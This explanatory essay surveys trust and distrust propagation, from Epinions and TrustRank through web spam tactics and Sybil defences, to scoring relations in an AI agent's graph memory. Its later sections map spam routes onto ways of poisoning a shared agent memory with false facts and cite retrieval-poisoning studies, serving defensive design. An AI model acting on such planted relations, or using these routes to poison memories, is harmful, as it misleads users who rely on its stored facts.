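Web links aren't labeled as approval or disapproval, so distrust on the web has to start from a list of spam that someone has compiled. On Epinions, a product review site, users could mark each other as trusted or distrusted. The site paid reviewers according to how often people read their reviews, which led to many attempts to game the system. Partly in response, Epinions added the distrust button about six months after launch.

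Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004), in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, used this network to test 81 ways of predicting whether one user would trust another. It had 131,829 users and 841,372 ratings, 85% of them positive. The ratings form two tables. T has a 1 in row i and column j if user i trusts user j, and D does the same for distrust. B stands for whichever beliefs the method spreads, either T alone or T − D. Four "atomic" steps produce new beliefs from old ones:

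| Step | Operator | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Direct propagation | B | i trusts j and j trusts k, so i should trust k |
| Co-citation | BᵀB | i and h both trust j, and h also trusts k, so i should trust k |
| Transpose trust | Bᵀ | i trusts j, so j should have some trust in i |
| Trust coupling | BBᵀ | i trusts j, and j and k trust the same people, so i should trust k |

A weighted sum combines them into a single step:

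C = a₁B + a₂BᵀB + a₃Bᵀ + a₄BBᵀ

The best general choice of weights was 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Multiplying by C several times builds longer chains of inference, and Cᵏ stands for k steps. Guha and colleagues then compared three treatments of distrust:

- **Ignored.** B = T, and the result after k steps is Cᵏ.
- **One step.** B = T, and the result is Cᵏ(T − D). Trust travels any distance, and the people it reaches then contribute their own likes and dislikes. If i distrusts j, i disregards j's opinions of others.
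- **Fully propagated.** B = T − D, and the result is Cᵏ. Distrust travels as negative trust.

To test a method, they hid one rating, predicted it from the rest, and repeated this for 3,250 ratings. Always answering "trust" would have been wrong only 15% of the time, so they also reported errors on a balanced set of 996 ratings, half of them distrust. With all four steps combined, and with the most successful way of turning scores into yes-or-no answers, the results were:

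| Treatment of distrust | Error, all hidden ratings | Error, balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| One step | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| Fully propagated | 7.9% | 18.0% |

One-step distrust had the lowest errors of any method in the study, 6.4% and 14.7%. On the balanced set, it made about 33 fewer mistakes than either alternative, but it was picked from 81 candidates on the same hidden ratings used to measure its error. The ranking also depended on how the team combined chains of different lengths. Full propagation sometimes did better when they added up short and long chains with a discount for length. When direct propagation was the only step, using distrust could increase the error. In one such comparison, the balanced error was 16.3% with distrust ignored, 20.5% with one-step distrust and 29.5% with full propagation.

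How scores were converted to answers affected the error more than how distrust was treated. When the method ignored distrust and used one cutoff for the whole network, it called everyone trustworthy and got half the balanced set wrong. The error fell to 18% when the method instead ranked j by score among the people i had already rated and gave j the majority label of those with the closest scores. This procedure uses i's own distrust ratings, so even the first row of the table draws on some distrust. In every row, a correct answer is a correct guess at a user's opinion, which may itself be unfair.

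### Is the enemy of an enemy a friend?

Full propagation has a problem even with three people. Suppose i distrusts j, and j distrusts k. If each distrust edge has the value −1, the chain from i to k has the value (−1) × (−1) = +1, which implies that i should trust k.

Guha and colleagues call this the multiplicative view and find it defensible if j's values are the reverse of i's. But i may just think that j has poor judgement, and j may think the same of k. On the additive view, the two values sum to −1 + (−1) = −2, so i distrusts k more than j. Which view fits depends on why i distrusts j, and a single number doesn't include the reason.

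Multiplication also gives odd results in loops. If i trusts j and j distrusts i, following the loop once gives i a score of −1 for itself. With further rounds, these derived scores can overwhelm the scores users stated directly.

Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2010), in *A novel approach to propagating distrust*, reject both views. They point out that in a long chain of distrust edges, the multiplicative answer flips each time the chain gets one person longer. You would hardly choose a doctor because people you distrust dislike that doctor, and it would be harsh to reject one because they approve. Their rule gives the person who is asking a trust of 1 and computes everyone else's as

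t(u) = max(0, Σ t(v) w(v,u))

Here w(v,u) is v's opinion of u, between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of v's opinions can add up to at most 1. In the three-person example, i has a trust of 1, the sum for j is −1, and the rule raises it to 0. Someone with a trust of 0 has no influence, whether their opinions are positive or negative, so the sum for k is 0 × (−1) = 0 and i has no opinion of k.

Stopping at zero differs from the one-step treatment, which Borgs and colleagues criticise for subtracting distrust too late. Suppose i divides its trust equally between u and v, u uses its whole say to distrust v, and v vouches for x. If distrust is subtracted at the end, v drops from 0.5 to 0 but x keeps the 0.5 that v passed on. Under the new rule, v's score is 0 from the start, so x gets nothing. Borgs and colleagues prove that theirs is the only rule that satisfies six conditions they consider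 reasonable, but they didn't test it on real ratings, so it has no error rate to compare with the Epinions results.

### False accusation

If distrust can spread, an attacker can use it to lower the scores of honest nodes. The simplest attempt is to link to them from known spam. This fails against Anti-Trust Rank, which passes distrust only backward, from a page to the pages that link to it, but it can work against methods that use links in both directions. Castillo and Davison describe one in which known spam starts with a score near −1 and each page's score comes partly from the pages that link to it. A link from known spam therefore lowers its target's score.

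An attacker can also trick an honest page into linking to spam, which puts it in C's position. Wu and Davison's defence, described in the survey, adds a page to the spam set only once there is enough evidence against it, so a single bad link need not get the page labelled as spam. Metaxas and DeStefano follow links backward from known spam for a few levels, then label only pages in the same strongly connected component, where a path of links leads from every page to every other. Links lead from C to S1 but not back, so this rule would not label C as spam. The spammer could defeat the rule by adding a link from S1 to A, which would put all five pages in one component.

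Where users can state distrust, an attacker can denounce an honest rival. Honest users may do little to offset this. According to Castillo and Davison, people in many online communities avoid giving negative ratings because they fear retaliation. A graph memory could make denunciation even easier. If it treated every contradiction as distrust, a message naming a false travel approver for the Lisbon office would also count against the true one.

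The rule from Borgs and colleagues limits the damage accusations can do by weighting each one in proportion to the accuser's own trust, so a thousand fake accounts that nobody trusts can denounce someone without any effect. An accuser with a trust of 0.1 can take at most 0.1 in total from all its targets, and any trust it uses for accusations is no longer available to support its friends.

An attacker who has earned real trust can still use distrust against an honest party. Suppose the person asking trusts both of them, u and v, at 0.5, and each uses all of its influence to denounce the other. Any division of 0.5 between them then satisfies the equations. Shrinking every opinion by a factor of 0.85, as a restart probability of 0.15 would, gives a single solution in which both score about 0.23. Only evidence from outside the graph can then show which one is honest.

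## How did spammers get trusted pages to link to them?

Under TrustRank, a spammer's link farm gains trust only through attack edges, which are links from honest pages to pages the spammer controls. Adding more pages to the farm doesn't increase its total trust.

In *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina sort web pages by how much control a spammer has over them. Spammers fully control their own pages and cannot change inaccessible pages. Other people maintain accessible pages, but a spammer can make small additions to them, such as a comment containing a link. Placing links on these pages is harder than on a spammer's own, so Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina assume that a spammer has a limited supply of them.

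The taxonomy draws on work with experts at a major search company but contains few measurements. Hand inspection of samples from two crawls in 2002 and 2003 had found that 6.9% and 8.1% of pages were spam, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated that 10–15% of the whole web was spam. They knew of no good data on how often spammers used each technique, so the routes below are not ranked by importance.

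### What farms gain by pooling

Spammers can also join their farms together. In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina worked out how much this raises ordinary PageRank. The best arrangement for two farms is for the two target pages to link only to each other, with no links back to the boosting pages. If the farms have k and m boosting pages, the first target's score is

π(target) = [(1 − α)k + (1 − α)²m] / [(2 − α)N] + 1/N

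With 100 boosting pages in each farm and α = 0.15, each target scores 86 times an even share, compared with about 46 times on its own. The combined score of all pages in both farms stays at 202 even shares. The targets gain because they no longer pass score back to boosting pages, which the spammer doesn't need anyone to find.

Larger alliances can leave some members worse off. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina give an example with ten farms, the smallest with 1,000 boosting pages and the largest with 10,000. If every target links to every other target, then by their formulas the smallest farm's target rises from 460 to about 4,150 even shares, and the largest's from about 4,600 to about 5,200. If the targets link in a ring instead, the largest farm's target falls from about 4,600 to about 4,320, so its owner would do better to leave, or could charge the other members for staying.

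None of this helps spammers against TrustRank, because its random walk never restarts inside a farm. Members of an alliance can share trust that one of them has obtained from outside, but they cannot create trust themselves.

Large farms are also fairly easy to detect. Spam mass, the share of a page's PageRank that comes from spam, flagged 25,000 sites in AltaVista's 2003 index, and about 95% of them were targets of link spam. However, it misses targets that get most of their score through links from outside the farm, because that score comes from good pages. A spammer with a few well-placed attack edges could therefore score well under TrustRank and escape detection by spam mass.

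### Links that the page's owner didn't write

TrustRank treats a link as a recommendation by whoever runs the page. On a blog with open comments, a visitor can add a link to a casino site at the end of a friendly remark, and the blog's trust flows to the casino. Guest books, message boards and wikis have the same weakness. Moderators sometimes miss these links because spammers can hide them, for example by attaching them to a transparent image one pixel wide.

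Web directories were an especially valuable target because they tended to have high PageRank. Some let site owners submit their own links, and editors didn't always check them. A spam site that got into a directory could become a seed, as 95 did in the Swiss directory that Wu and colleagues used.

One countermeasure is the nofollow attribute, a label that site owners add to a link's code to ask search engines not to pass ranking credit through it. In the equation for the random walk, this amounts to deleting the link from P. If a blog labels every link in its comments, readers can still click a spammer's link, but the spammer gains no trust from it. The label distinguishes links the owner chose from links visitors added, which the link graph otherwise doesn't do. It works only where a site applies it, though, and Google notes in its current spam policies that site owners are often unaware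 of the spam their users have posted.

Nofollow doesn't help if the attacker has broken into the site, because the attacker then writes the link's code. Google's policies describe intruders who add new pages, insert hidden links into existing ones, or redirect some visitors elsewhere. Hackers often show search engines a different version of the page from the one people see, which makes the intrusion harder for the owner to notice. In the link graph, an injected link looks the same as one the owner wrote.

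### Useful pages with hidden links

Spammers can also get links from pages they can't edit by persuading honest people to add them. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's taxonomy describes the honey pot, a set of pages that offer something useful, such as copies of Unix documentation, but also contain hidden links to spam. When programmers link to the documentation, trust flows from their pages to the honey pot and on to the spam.

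TrustRank assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones. A honey pot gets around this by looking like a good page, so a programmer who links to it has made a reasonable choice based on its visible content. Distrust propagation can trace the spam back to the honey pot, but going back one more step would also put the programmers who linked to it under some suspicion.

Google's policies ban hidden text and links, including white text on a white background and links attached to a single small character. This gives Google grounds to act against a honey pot that hides its links to spam. A honey pot with a visible link would be harder to classify, because many legitimate sites link to low-quality ones.

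### Bought links

The simplest way to get a link from a trusted page is to pay its owner. The owner still chooses to add the link, but does so for money instead of using the judgement that TrustRank relies on. Google's list of link spam also includes free products given in exchange for a review with a link, paid articles whose links pass ranking credit, contracts that require a link, and excessive link exchanges ("link to me and I'll link to you").

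Google accepts paid links as a normal part of advertising, provided the seller labels them "nofollow" or "sponsored" so that they don't pass ranking credit. An honest advertiser loses little by this, because the advert still brings visitors. But a buyer who wants ranking credit needs the link to be unlabelled, so the rule depends on Google finding paid links when both buyer and seller want to hide the payment.

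Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations, and sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from results. The policies don't specify when Google ignores a bought link and when it penalises a site for it. If Google penalised sites for incoming links, spammers could harm a rival by buying bad links to the rival's site.

### Expired domains

Other sites often keep linking to a domain after its owner gives it up, so a spammer who buys the domain inherits those links. For example, links to a charity's site may remain for years after the charity closes and lets its domain name expire.

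TrustRank cannot detect the sale. The sale doesn't change the seeds or links, so r and P stay the same and the equation gives the same score. The people who linked to the site were right to trust the charity, but the site now has a different owner. A seed could be sold too, and Gyöngyi and colleagues reduced that risk by choosing seeds run by identifiable organisations.

Buying expired domains was already in the 2005 taxonomy. Google gave the practice its own policy in March 2024, after seeing it grow (*What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*, 2024). The current text covers buying an expired domain mainly to manipulate rankings with content of little or no value to users. Its examples include casino content on a former primary school's site and medical products for sale on a former charity's site. The rule depends on the buyer's purpose, so someone who buys an old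 domain for a real new business doesn't break it. Google therefore can't enforce the rule from ownership records alone and has to judge what the new owner is doing with the domain.

### Content on a trusted host

Spammers don't need a link if a trusted site publishes their content. Search marketers call this parasite SEO (search engine optimisation). For example, a newspaper might rent a section of its site to a coupon company, whose pages then rank higher in search results than they would on the company's own domain.

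The AltaVista version of TrustRank would have been vulnerable to this because it treated each site as a single node, so every page on a trusted site had the same score, whoever wrote it. Google's policies describe a similar shortcut in its own ranking, a general presumption that individual pages, including new ones, match the quality of the other pages on the domain. This lets a search engine rank a newspaper's new article before anyone has linked to it, but it also helps a casino page that a tenant publishes on the newspaper's site.

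Google introduced its site reputation abuse policy in March 2024 and widened it that November, according to *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026). The policy now applies when a site hosts third-party content mainly because of ranking signals the site has already earned, chiefly through its own content. One example is a medical site with an advertising page about the "best casinos". The policy doesn't cover forums, syndicated news, opinion columns, or advertising meant for the site's own readers.

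To tell these apart, a human reviewer considers how much the host controls the content. The reviewer checks whether the pages match the rest of the site in design and quality, who takes responsibility for them, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. Google would probably leave alone a newspaper's coupon section that staff help choose and readers can reach from the home page. But it would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oil that copies a marketplace's text and is not linked from the publication's menus.

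A publisher can resolve its own violation by removing the content, but Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warns that moving the content to another established site may break the same rule there. Moving it to a new domain is much less likely to, because a new domain has no reputation to exploit.

### The dispute over Google's policy in Europe

Publishers complained that Google was punishing an ordinary source of income. On 13 November 2025, the European Commission opened formal proceedings under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. The Act regulates the largest online platforms. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation Into Google's Search Policy* explains that it requires Google to give businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search engine, and to apply the same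 standard to ranking. The maximum fine was 10% of worldwide annual turnover.

Google called the investigation misguided. In *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, it argued that the case could harm millions of users and pointed out that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim. By May 2026, however, Google had offered changes to avoid a fine, The Star reported in *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026).

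Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced on 28 August that penalties imposed by human reviewers under this policy would stop affecting search results for users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) from 30 August. There, Google may instead treat a section of a site as separate from its host, so that over time the section ranks on its own merits. The penalties still apply outside the EEA. *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (Rijo, 2026) points out that a newspaper's coupon page can therefore rank well in Berlin and poorly in Boston.

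According to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), a Commission spokesman welcomed the "repeal" of a policy that had unfairly penalised publishers, while Google calls the change an adjustment to enforcement. The written policy still covers Europe, but without the penalty. The Commission plans to monitor how Google applies it.

The two remedies correspond to the difference between distrust and a lack of trust. A penalty pushes a page below the position it would otherwise have, whereas separation removes only the advantage the page gets from its host. Rijo compares separation to withdrawing a subsidy and notes that both may leave a coupon page in about the same place. Separation does less damage when the reviewer is wrong, because a good section can still rank high on its own. It is also slower, because the section doesn't lose the host's ranking signals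 at once, and Google gives no timetable.

### Does Google run TrustRank?

Public documents don't establish that Google runs TrustRank itself, though people often say it does. The documents do show that links pass ranking credit, that a site's reputation affects how its pages rank, and that reviewers can override the result. The closest thing to TrustRank they describe is a signal in the US antitrust notes that measures distance from a known good source.

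The spam policies never mention TrustRank, and their presumption about domains differs from TrustRank because it depends on where a page is hosted rather than on links. Google may well use a descendant of the 2004 algorithm, but its countermeasures aren't evidence of how well TrustRank works in practice.

### Matching routes into a graph memory

People now manipulate AI-written answers as well as search results. On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also cover generative AI responses in Search, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* describes a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools to state falsely that he had won a hot dog championship in South Dakota.

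An agent's graph memory has entry points with a similar structure. The table matches each web route to one of them, using as an example the assistant that stores who approves travel for the Lisbon office.

| Route on the web | What it exploits | Matching route into a graph memory |
|---|---|---|
| Comment, guest book or directory link | Outsiders can write on a trusted page | Any user of the shared assistant can name a false travel approver. |
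| Hacked page | The system can't tell an intruder from the owner | An attacker takes over the office manager's account and names the false approver from there. |
| Honey pot | Useful content attracts honest support | An employee saves an accurate guide to business travel in Lisbon that contains one false relation. |
| Bought link | A trusted party vouches for something in return for payment | Someone pays the office manager to record a false approver. |
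| Expired domain | Trust outlasts the owner who earned it | A travel website that the agent has relied on for years gets a new owner, who adds a false relation. |
| Content on a reputable host | The host's reputation covers everything on it | An outsider's text reaches the agent through the company's document search, and the memory credits it to the company. |

These pairs are alike only in structure, and the web evidence doesn't show how often each route would work against an agent. ShadowMerge did test open write access, since its attacker was an ordinary user of a shared memory.

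## How much trust can an attacker gain from one good link?

Under TrustRank, the trust a link farm gains from an attack edge depends on the score of the honest page that links to it and on how many links that page has. For example, an honest page with a score of 0.1 and ten links, one of them to the farm, adds 0.01 to λ, which is the score that reaches the farm through outside links, as in the farm formula above.

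At each step, the random walk restarts with probability α and otherwise follows a link. It never restarts inside the farm, so it can only be there if it was there a step earlier or has just crossed an attack edge:

F = (1 − α)(F + λ)

Solving for F gives

F = λ(1 − α)/α

With α = 0.15, the farm ends up with 5.67 times λ. Adding pages doesn't raise this total, because the formula doesn't include the number of farm pages. If the farm also linked back to honest pages, it would keep less for the same λ.

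### One careless link in the five-page web

Take the honest pages A, B and C and the farm pages S1 and S2 from the TrustRank example, and add a link from B to S1. A is still the only seed. The equations become

- A = 0.15 + 0.85 × C
- B = 0.85 × A/2
- C = 0.85 × (A/2 + B/2)
- S1 = 0.85 × (B/2 + S2)
- S2 = 0.85 × S1

The web is invented, and the scores below come from solving these equations, not from a published experiment.

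| Page | Trust without the link | Trust with the link B→S1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.452 | 0.309 |
| B | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| C | 0.356 | 0.187 |
| S1 | 0 | 0.201 |
| S2 | 0 | 0.171 |

The farm now holds 37% of all trust, and S1 outranks two honest pages. B passes 0.066, half its score, along the attack edge, and 5.67 times that is 0.37. When C made the careless link in the distrust example, the farm held 50%, because C has more trust to pass on. On the real web, one link from an ordinary page would carry a tiny fraction of all trust, but the multiplier would be the same.

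A higher restart probability reduces the leak. With α = 0.5, the multiplier falls to 1 and the farm's share to 7%. But honest pages far from the seeds also lose trust, so a search engine can't raise α very far without ignoring much of the web.

The formula applies only when every seed is honest. If a fraction s of restarts lands on farm pages, the total becomes F = s + λ(1 − α)/α. If every seed received an equal share of restarts, the 95 spam sites among Wu and colleagues' 20,005 Swiss seeds would make s about 0.5%, before counting any attack edges.

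### One false identity is enough

Sybils are false identities run by one attacker. EigenTrust, a reputation system from 2003, applied personalised PageRank to file-sharing networks, where some users offer fake or infected files. Each user counts the good downloads from every other user and subtracts the bad ones. EigenTrust sets negative results to zero and scales each user's remaining results to add up to 1, which gives the step probabilities in P. The walk restarts at a few "pre-trusted" users chosen by the operators, so the leak formula applies too.

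In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman (2007) tested EigenTrust in a simulated market and averaged the results over 100 attackers. Each attacker exchanged good ratings with its own Sybils. One Sybil raised the attacker's score measurably, and 50 Sybils more than doubled it. Sybils created by a pre-trusted user scored nine times as high, on average, as Sybils created by other users.

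These gains are consistent with the formula, which limits the combined total for the attacker and its Sybils. The attacker gains by keeping the walk from leaving. In the five-page web, a walk that reaches S1 goes to S2 and back unless it restarts. With α = 0.15, it visits S1 an average of 3.6 times per arrival, compared with once if it never came back.

*Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* (Liu, Parkes and Seuken, 2016) proved that this two-page loop is the attacker's best strategy against personalised PageRank. The attacker drops every link to honest nodes and exchanges links with one Sybil, and adding a second Sybil brings no further gain. Traupman's attackers did benefit from more Sybils because they had also rated real trading partners, and each extra Sybil made the walk less likely to leave through those ratings.

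### Can any score make Sybils useless?

In 2005, Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function can be Sybil-proof. A function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of links, so renaming the nodes doesn't change them. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) points out that this class includes scores like PageRank.

The proof relies on the attacker being able to copy the whole graph. The owner of S1 could create pages A′, B′ and C′ with the same links among them as A, B and C, along with copies of the farm pages. A rule that considers only links cannot distinguish A′ from A, so it must give them the same score. The attacker then owns a page that ties with the best honest page and can use it instead of S1.

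A list of seeds defeats this trick because A is on the list and A′ isn't. Relabelling A as A′ changes the scores unless the operator also changes the list, so the copying argument fails, although Traupman classes EigenTrust as symmetric on the grounds that its start set is the same for every query. A score that escapes the theorem still isn't necessarily Sybil-proof, because the two-page loop works even with honest seeds.

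Cheng and Friedman also set a very strict standard, under which no node may improve its rank at all by creating Sybils. A defender might settle for limiting how much a node can improve its rank this way.

### Counting arrivals instead of visits

In *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008) removed the benefit of loops by scoring a page on whether the walk reaches it, rather than on the time spent there, as PageRank does. Their score, rep(v), is the probability that the walk reaches page v before its first restart. The walk can follow v's links only after it has reached v, so v can't raise its own score by changing them.

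The two scores are related by

π(v) = α rep(v) / (1 − ret(v))

where ret(v) is the chance that a walk leaving v comes back before restarting. An attacker who builds a loop raises ret(v), and hitting time leaves that factor out. For the five-page web with the link from B to S1, the two methods give:

| Page | Personalised PageRank | Hitting-time score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.309 | 1.000 |
| B | 0.131 | 0.665 |
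| C | 0.187 | 0.606 |
| S1 | 0.201 | 0.372 |
| S2 | 0.171 | 0.316 |

S1 drops from second place to fourth, and both farm pages now rank below every honest page. The hitting-time scores don't add up to 1, because one walk can reach several pages. S1's score of 0.372 equals the farm's share of trust under PageRank, since a walk that enters this farm stays until it restarts. Hitting time therefore doesn't reduce the amount of trust that leaks into the farm, and a farm page with a good enough attack edge can still outrank a poorly connected honest page.

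Hopcroft and Sheldon proved that changing a page's own links can't move it above a page with at least twice its score. Sybils can help only if the random walk restarts at them. If a fraction ρ of restarts lands on Sybils, they can raise page v's score from rep(v) to at most (1 − ρ)rep(v) + ρ. When the walk restarts only at honest seeds, ρ is zero and adding Sybils doesn't raise the score.

Liu and colleagues tested a version in which the walk starts from whoever is asking. In simulations with 500 honest identities, adding one Sybil raised a cheating agent by about 70 places on average under personalised PageRank, while the hitting-time version was robust no matter how many Sybils the agent added. When honest agents chose the partner with the highest score, their transactions succeeded most often under hitting time if more than about 4% of agents cheated in sparse networks, or 10% in dense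 ones. Simpler scores did slightly better when fewer agents cheated.

The calculation is slower than PageRank, but a program can estimate the scores by running many walks from the seeds and counting how many reach each page. An accurate estimate for a page that few walks reach requires a very large number of walks.

### How many false identities per attack edge?

Some attackers would rather have many accepted accounts than one with a high score, for example to win a vote. Defences against this limit how many false identities get in through each attack edge. They use social networks in which both sides have agreed to every link.

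SybilGuard accepts a newcomer only if a path from the newcomer meets a path from the honest user who is checking. Each user fixes in advance which outgoing link a path takes from each incoming link, so two paths that cross the same link in the same direction follow the same route from then on. All the Sybils' paths through one attack edge therefore merge and differ only in how many steps they have left. If paths are l steps long, fewer than l different ones can emerge from each attack edge, and because SybilGuard registers one identity per path, the same limit applies to the identities an attacker can register through that edge.

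Those paths have to be long, on the order of √n log n steps for n honest users, so each attack edge admits many Sybils. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, in *SybilLimit*, reduced the limit to the order of log n by using many short paths. In a synthetic network with a million honest users, the two methods compare as follows:

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Sybils accepted per attack edge | about 2,000 | about 10 |
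| Attack edges beyond which the guarantee fails | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |
| Attack edges needed for Sybils to outnumber honest users | 500 | nearly 100,000 |

Yu and colleagues also proved that any defence of this type must accept at least some constant number of Sybils per attack edge. That number can't be zero, because an attacker's account with one real friend can look just like an honest newcomer's.

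Both guarantees assume that the honest part of the network is fast mixing, meaning that after about log n steps, a random walk's position barely depends on where it started. If honest users form groups with few links between them, an honest group can look like a cluster of Sybils. Yu and colleagues found that walks mixed well within 10 to 20 steps on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of computer science authors. Later measurements showed slower mixing in some social networks.

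### SybilRank on a real social network

*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) introduces SybilRank, which ranks accounts so human moderators know where to look for fakes. It is designed for networks with mutual friendships. Like TrustRank, it starts with all trust on vetted accounts. In every round, each account splits its trust equally among its friends. After about log n rounds, where n is the number of accounts, SybilRank divides each account's trust by its number of friends and sorts the accounts by the result.

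The walk never restarts, because restarts would give high trust to Sybils close to the seeds. Without restarts, the walk must stop early. In a nine-account example, four rounds leave all five honest accounts with more trust per friend than any of the four Sybils. After more than 50 rounds, all nine accounts have about the same trust per friend.

Cao and colleagues proved that the number of Sybils ranked above honest accounts is at most on the order of log n per attack edge. The proof assumes that honest users form a fast-mixing network and that attack edges are placed at random. An attacker who knows the seeds can do better by befriending people near them. When Cao and colleagues simulated this attack, every method they tested became less accurate, although SybilRank was the most stable. Keeping the seeds secret would help, but *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano,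 2016) compares reliance on secrecy in reputation systems to cryptography before it had a formal theory.

The field test used the complete friendship graph of Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users in August 2011. The team used software to divide the graph into communities, inspected four accounts in each, and used those that passed as seeds. They then checked samples from the bottom of SybilRank's list:

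- All 2,000 accounts they inspected at the very bottom were fake.
- Among the lowest 200,000 accounts, about 90% were fake. When Tuenti's moderators followed up users' complaints, only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake.
- Above the lowest 200,000, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then 10%.

The team estimated that moderators could find about 180,000 fakes in 570 hours, compared with 10,300 hours if they relied on complaints. This is strong evidence that SybilRank helps moderators find fakes in bulk, but it doesn't show how many fakes SybilRank missed, because Tuenti kept the total confidential. Cao and colleagues attribute the abrupt fall to fakes with many real friends, which can rank high. An attacker poisoning an agent's memory may need only one high-ranking account.

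### When attack edges are easy to get

All these guarantees weaken if Sybils can easily befriend honest users. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) studied Sybil accounts identified by the Chinese social network Renren. Many had numerous links to honest users but none to other Sybils. According to Cao and colleagues, an earlier report on Renren found that 70% of the detected fakes had no links to other fakes.

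An attack like this has more attack edges than Sybils, so a limit of ten Sybils per attack edge excludes none of them. Cao and colleagues reply that Tuenti was different because people could join only by invitation, so every fake had at least one link to whoever invited it. They also found that Tuenti's fakes often linked to one another. Both findings can be true, and they suggest that the rules for joining a network affect how well a graph-based defence works.

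*Social Turing Tests*, a study of Sybils on Facebook and Renren, similarly reports that sophisticated attackers create realistic accounts that befriend real users. Boshmaf (2016) describes Íntegro, a defence designed for such cases. It predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and gives their links less weight, so less trust crosses the attack edges. At Tuenti, Íntegro identified fakes with up to ten times SybilRank's precision. The prediction only has to be better than chance, but it requires information about users that the graph doesn't provide.

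Íntegro reduces what each attack edge adds to λ in the leak formula. An attacker can make up for this with more edges, because a seed-based score can limit the gain from each edge but not how many edges the attacker obtains. Suppose an honest page holds 0.1% of all trust and has ten links. With α = 0.15, one link from it to the farm gives the farm about 0.06% of all trust. One such link from each of a hundred similar pages would give the farm about 5.4%, allowing for the trust that the honest pages lose as the farm gains.

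The number of attack edges depends on who can create a link and how hard it is to create one. If trust flowed along every relation in the shared office memory, each chat message naming a false travel approver would create an attack edge.

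## What has to change to score a relation instead of a web page?

TrustRank doesn't carry over directly to a graph of facts because the edges in that graph aren't endorsements. A hyperlink can count as one author vouching for another's page, but the edge in (insulin, treats, diabetes) only connects a drug to a disease. If trust flows along such edges, the scores measure how well connected each entity is, and the relation itself gets no score.

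In a small fictional graph, insulin has a true edge to diabetes and a false one to asthma. Asthma also has edges to three other drugs, while diabetes has no other edges. If a random walk can cross edges in both directions and restarts at insulin with probability α = 0.15, diabetes scores 0.14 and asthma 0.32. Asthma scores higher because it has more neighbours. Checking the seed more carefully wouldn't help, because an expert who confirms that insulin is a real drug has not checked what it treats.

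### Giving each relation its own node

The fix is to turn each relation into a node, a step database designers call reification. Records that assert the relation (Lisbon office, travel approver, Marta Reyes) then link to it, and writers link to their records. Other links show which records support or contradict each other, and which original a summary came from. The agent can still search the old graph of entities to find facts, and use this second graph to decide which to rely on.

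HippoRAG 2's passage nodes are part of this structure, but they link only to single phrases. Two passages that name different approvers both link to "Lisbon office", and no node represents either claim as a whole.

Trust should flow along only some of the links in the new graph:

| Link | Should trust flow along it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Writer to record | Yes | Writers choose what they write. |
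| Record to the relation it asserts | Yes | The record is evidence for the relation. |
| Original to its summary | Yes, up to the original's own trust | A summary adds no new evidence. |
| Record to a record it quotes | Only if it agrees with the quoted claim | People also quote claims to refute them. |
| Relation to another that follows from it | Yes | If the first is true, so is the second. |
| Relation to the record that asserts it | Not in a seeded walk | An attacker can copy true facts into a false document. |
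| Relation to a conflicting relation | No | A conflict can carry distrust, but only in proportion to the accuser's own trust. |
| Relation to the entities in it | No | Mentioning an entity doesn't vouch for it. |

In *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) applied PageRank to reports on cyberattacks. They point out that a report may cite an older one to refute it, which still raises the older one's score, so they had an LLM judge how far two reports agreed. The LLM still linked some clean reports to malicious ones, largely because the malicious reports also contained correct information.

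Jia and colleagues also tried a graph in which each node was a single claim, linked to the claims it implied. This separated clean from poisoned material well, but it produced so many small claims that the team found it hard to convert their scores into document scores. An agent memory that retrieves relations wouldn't need that conversion, but it would need trusted seeds. AuthRank's walk can restart at any node, as in ordinary PageRank, so an attacker could raise a false claim's score by adding many other claims that imply it. The team assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the ranking.

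### A registry against three false documents

Suppose a company keeps a registry R of approved policies, and R has a trust score of 1. R links to D1, a travel policy that names Marta Reyes as the approver for Lisbon. An attacker has stored three documents that all name the same wrong person. As in TrustRank, each node passes on 0.85 of its trust, split equally among the nodes it links to. The example is fictional, and its scores are calculated rather than measured.

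A majority vote picks the wrong approver by three to one. With seeded trust, D1 scores 0.85 and the true relation scores 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. No path leads from R to the attacker's documents, so the false relation scores 0 however many documents the attacker adds.

Now suppose D1 also quotes one of the attacker's documents, and the memory treats the quotation as an ordinary link. D1 splits its trust in two, so the true relation and the quoted document each get 0.36. The quoted document passes 0.85 of that to the false relation, which scores 0.31. A second quotation reverses the ranking:

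| What D1 links to | True relation | False relation |
|---|---|---|
| The true relation only | 0.72 | 0 |
| The true relation and one attacker document | 0.36 | 0.31 |
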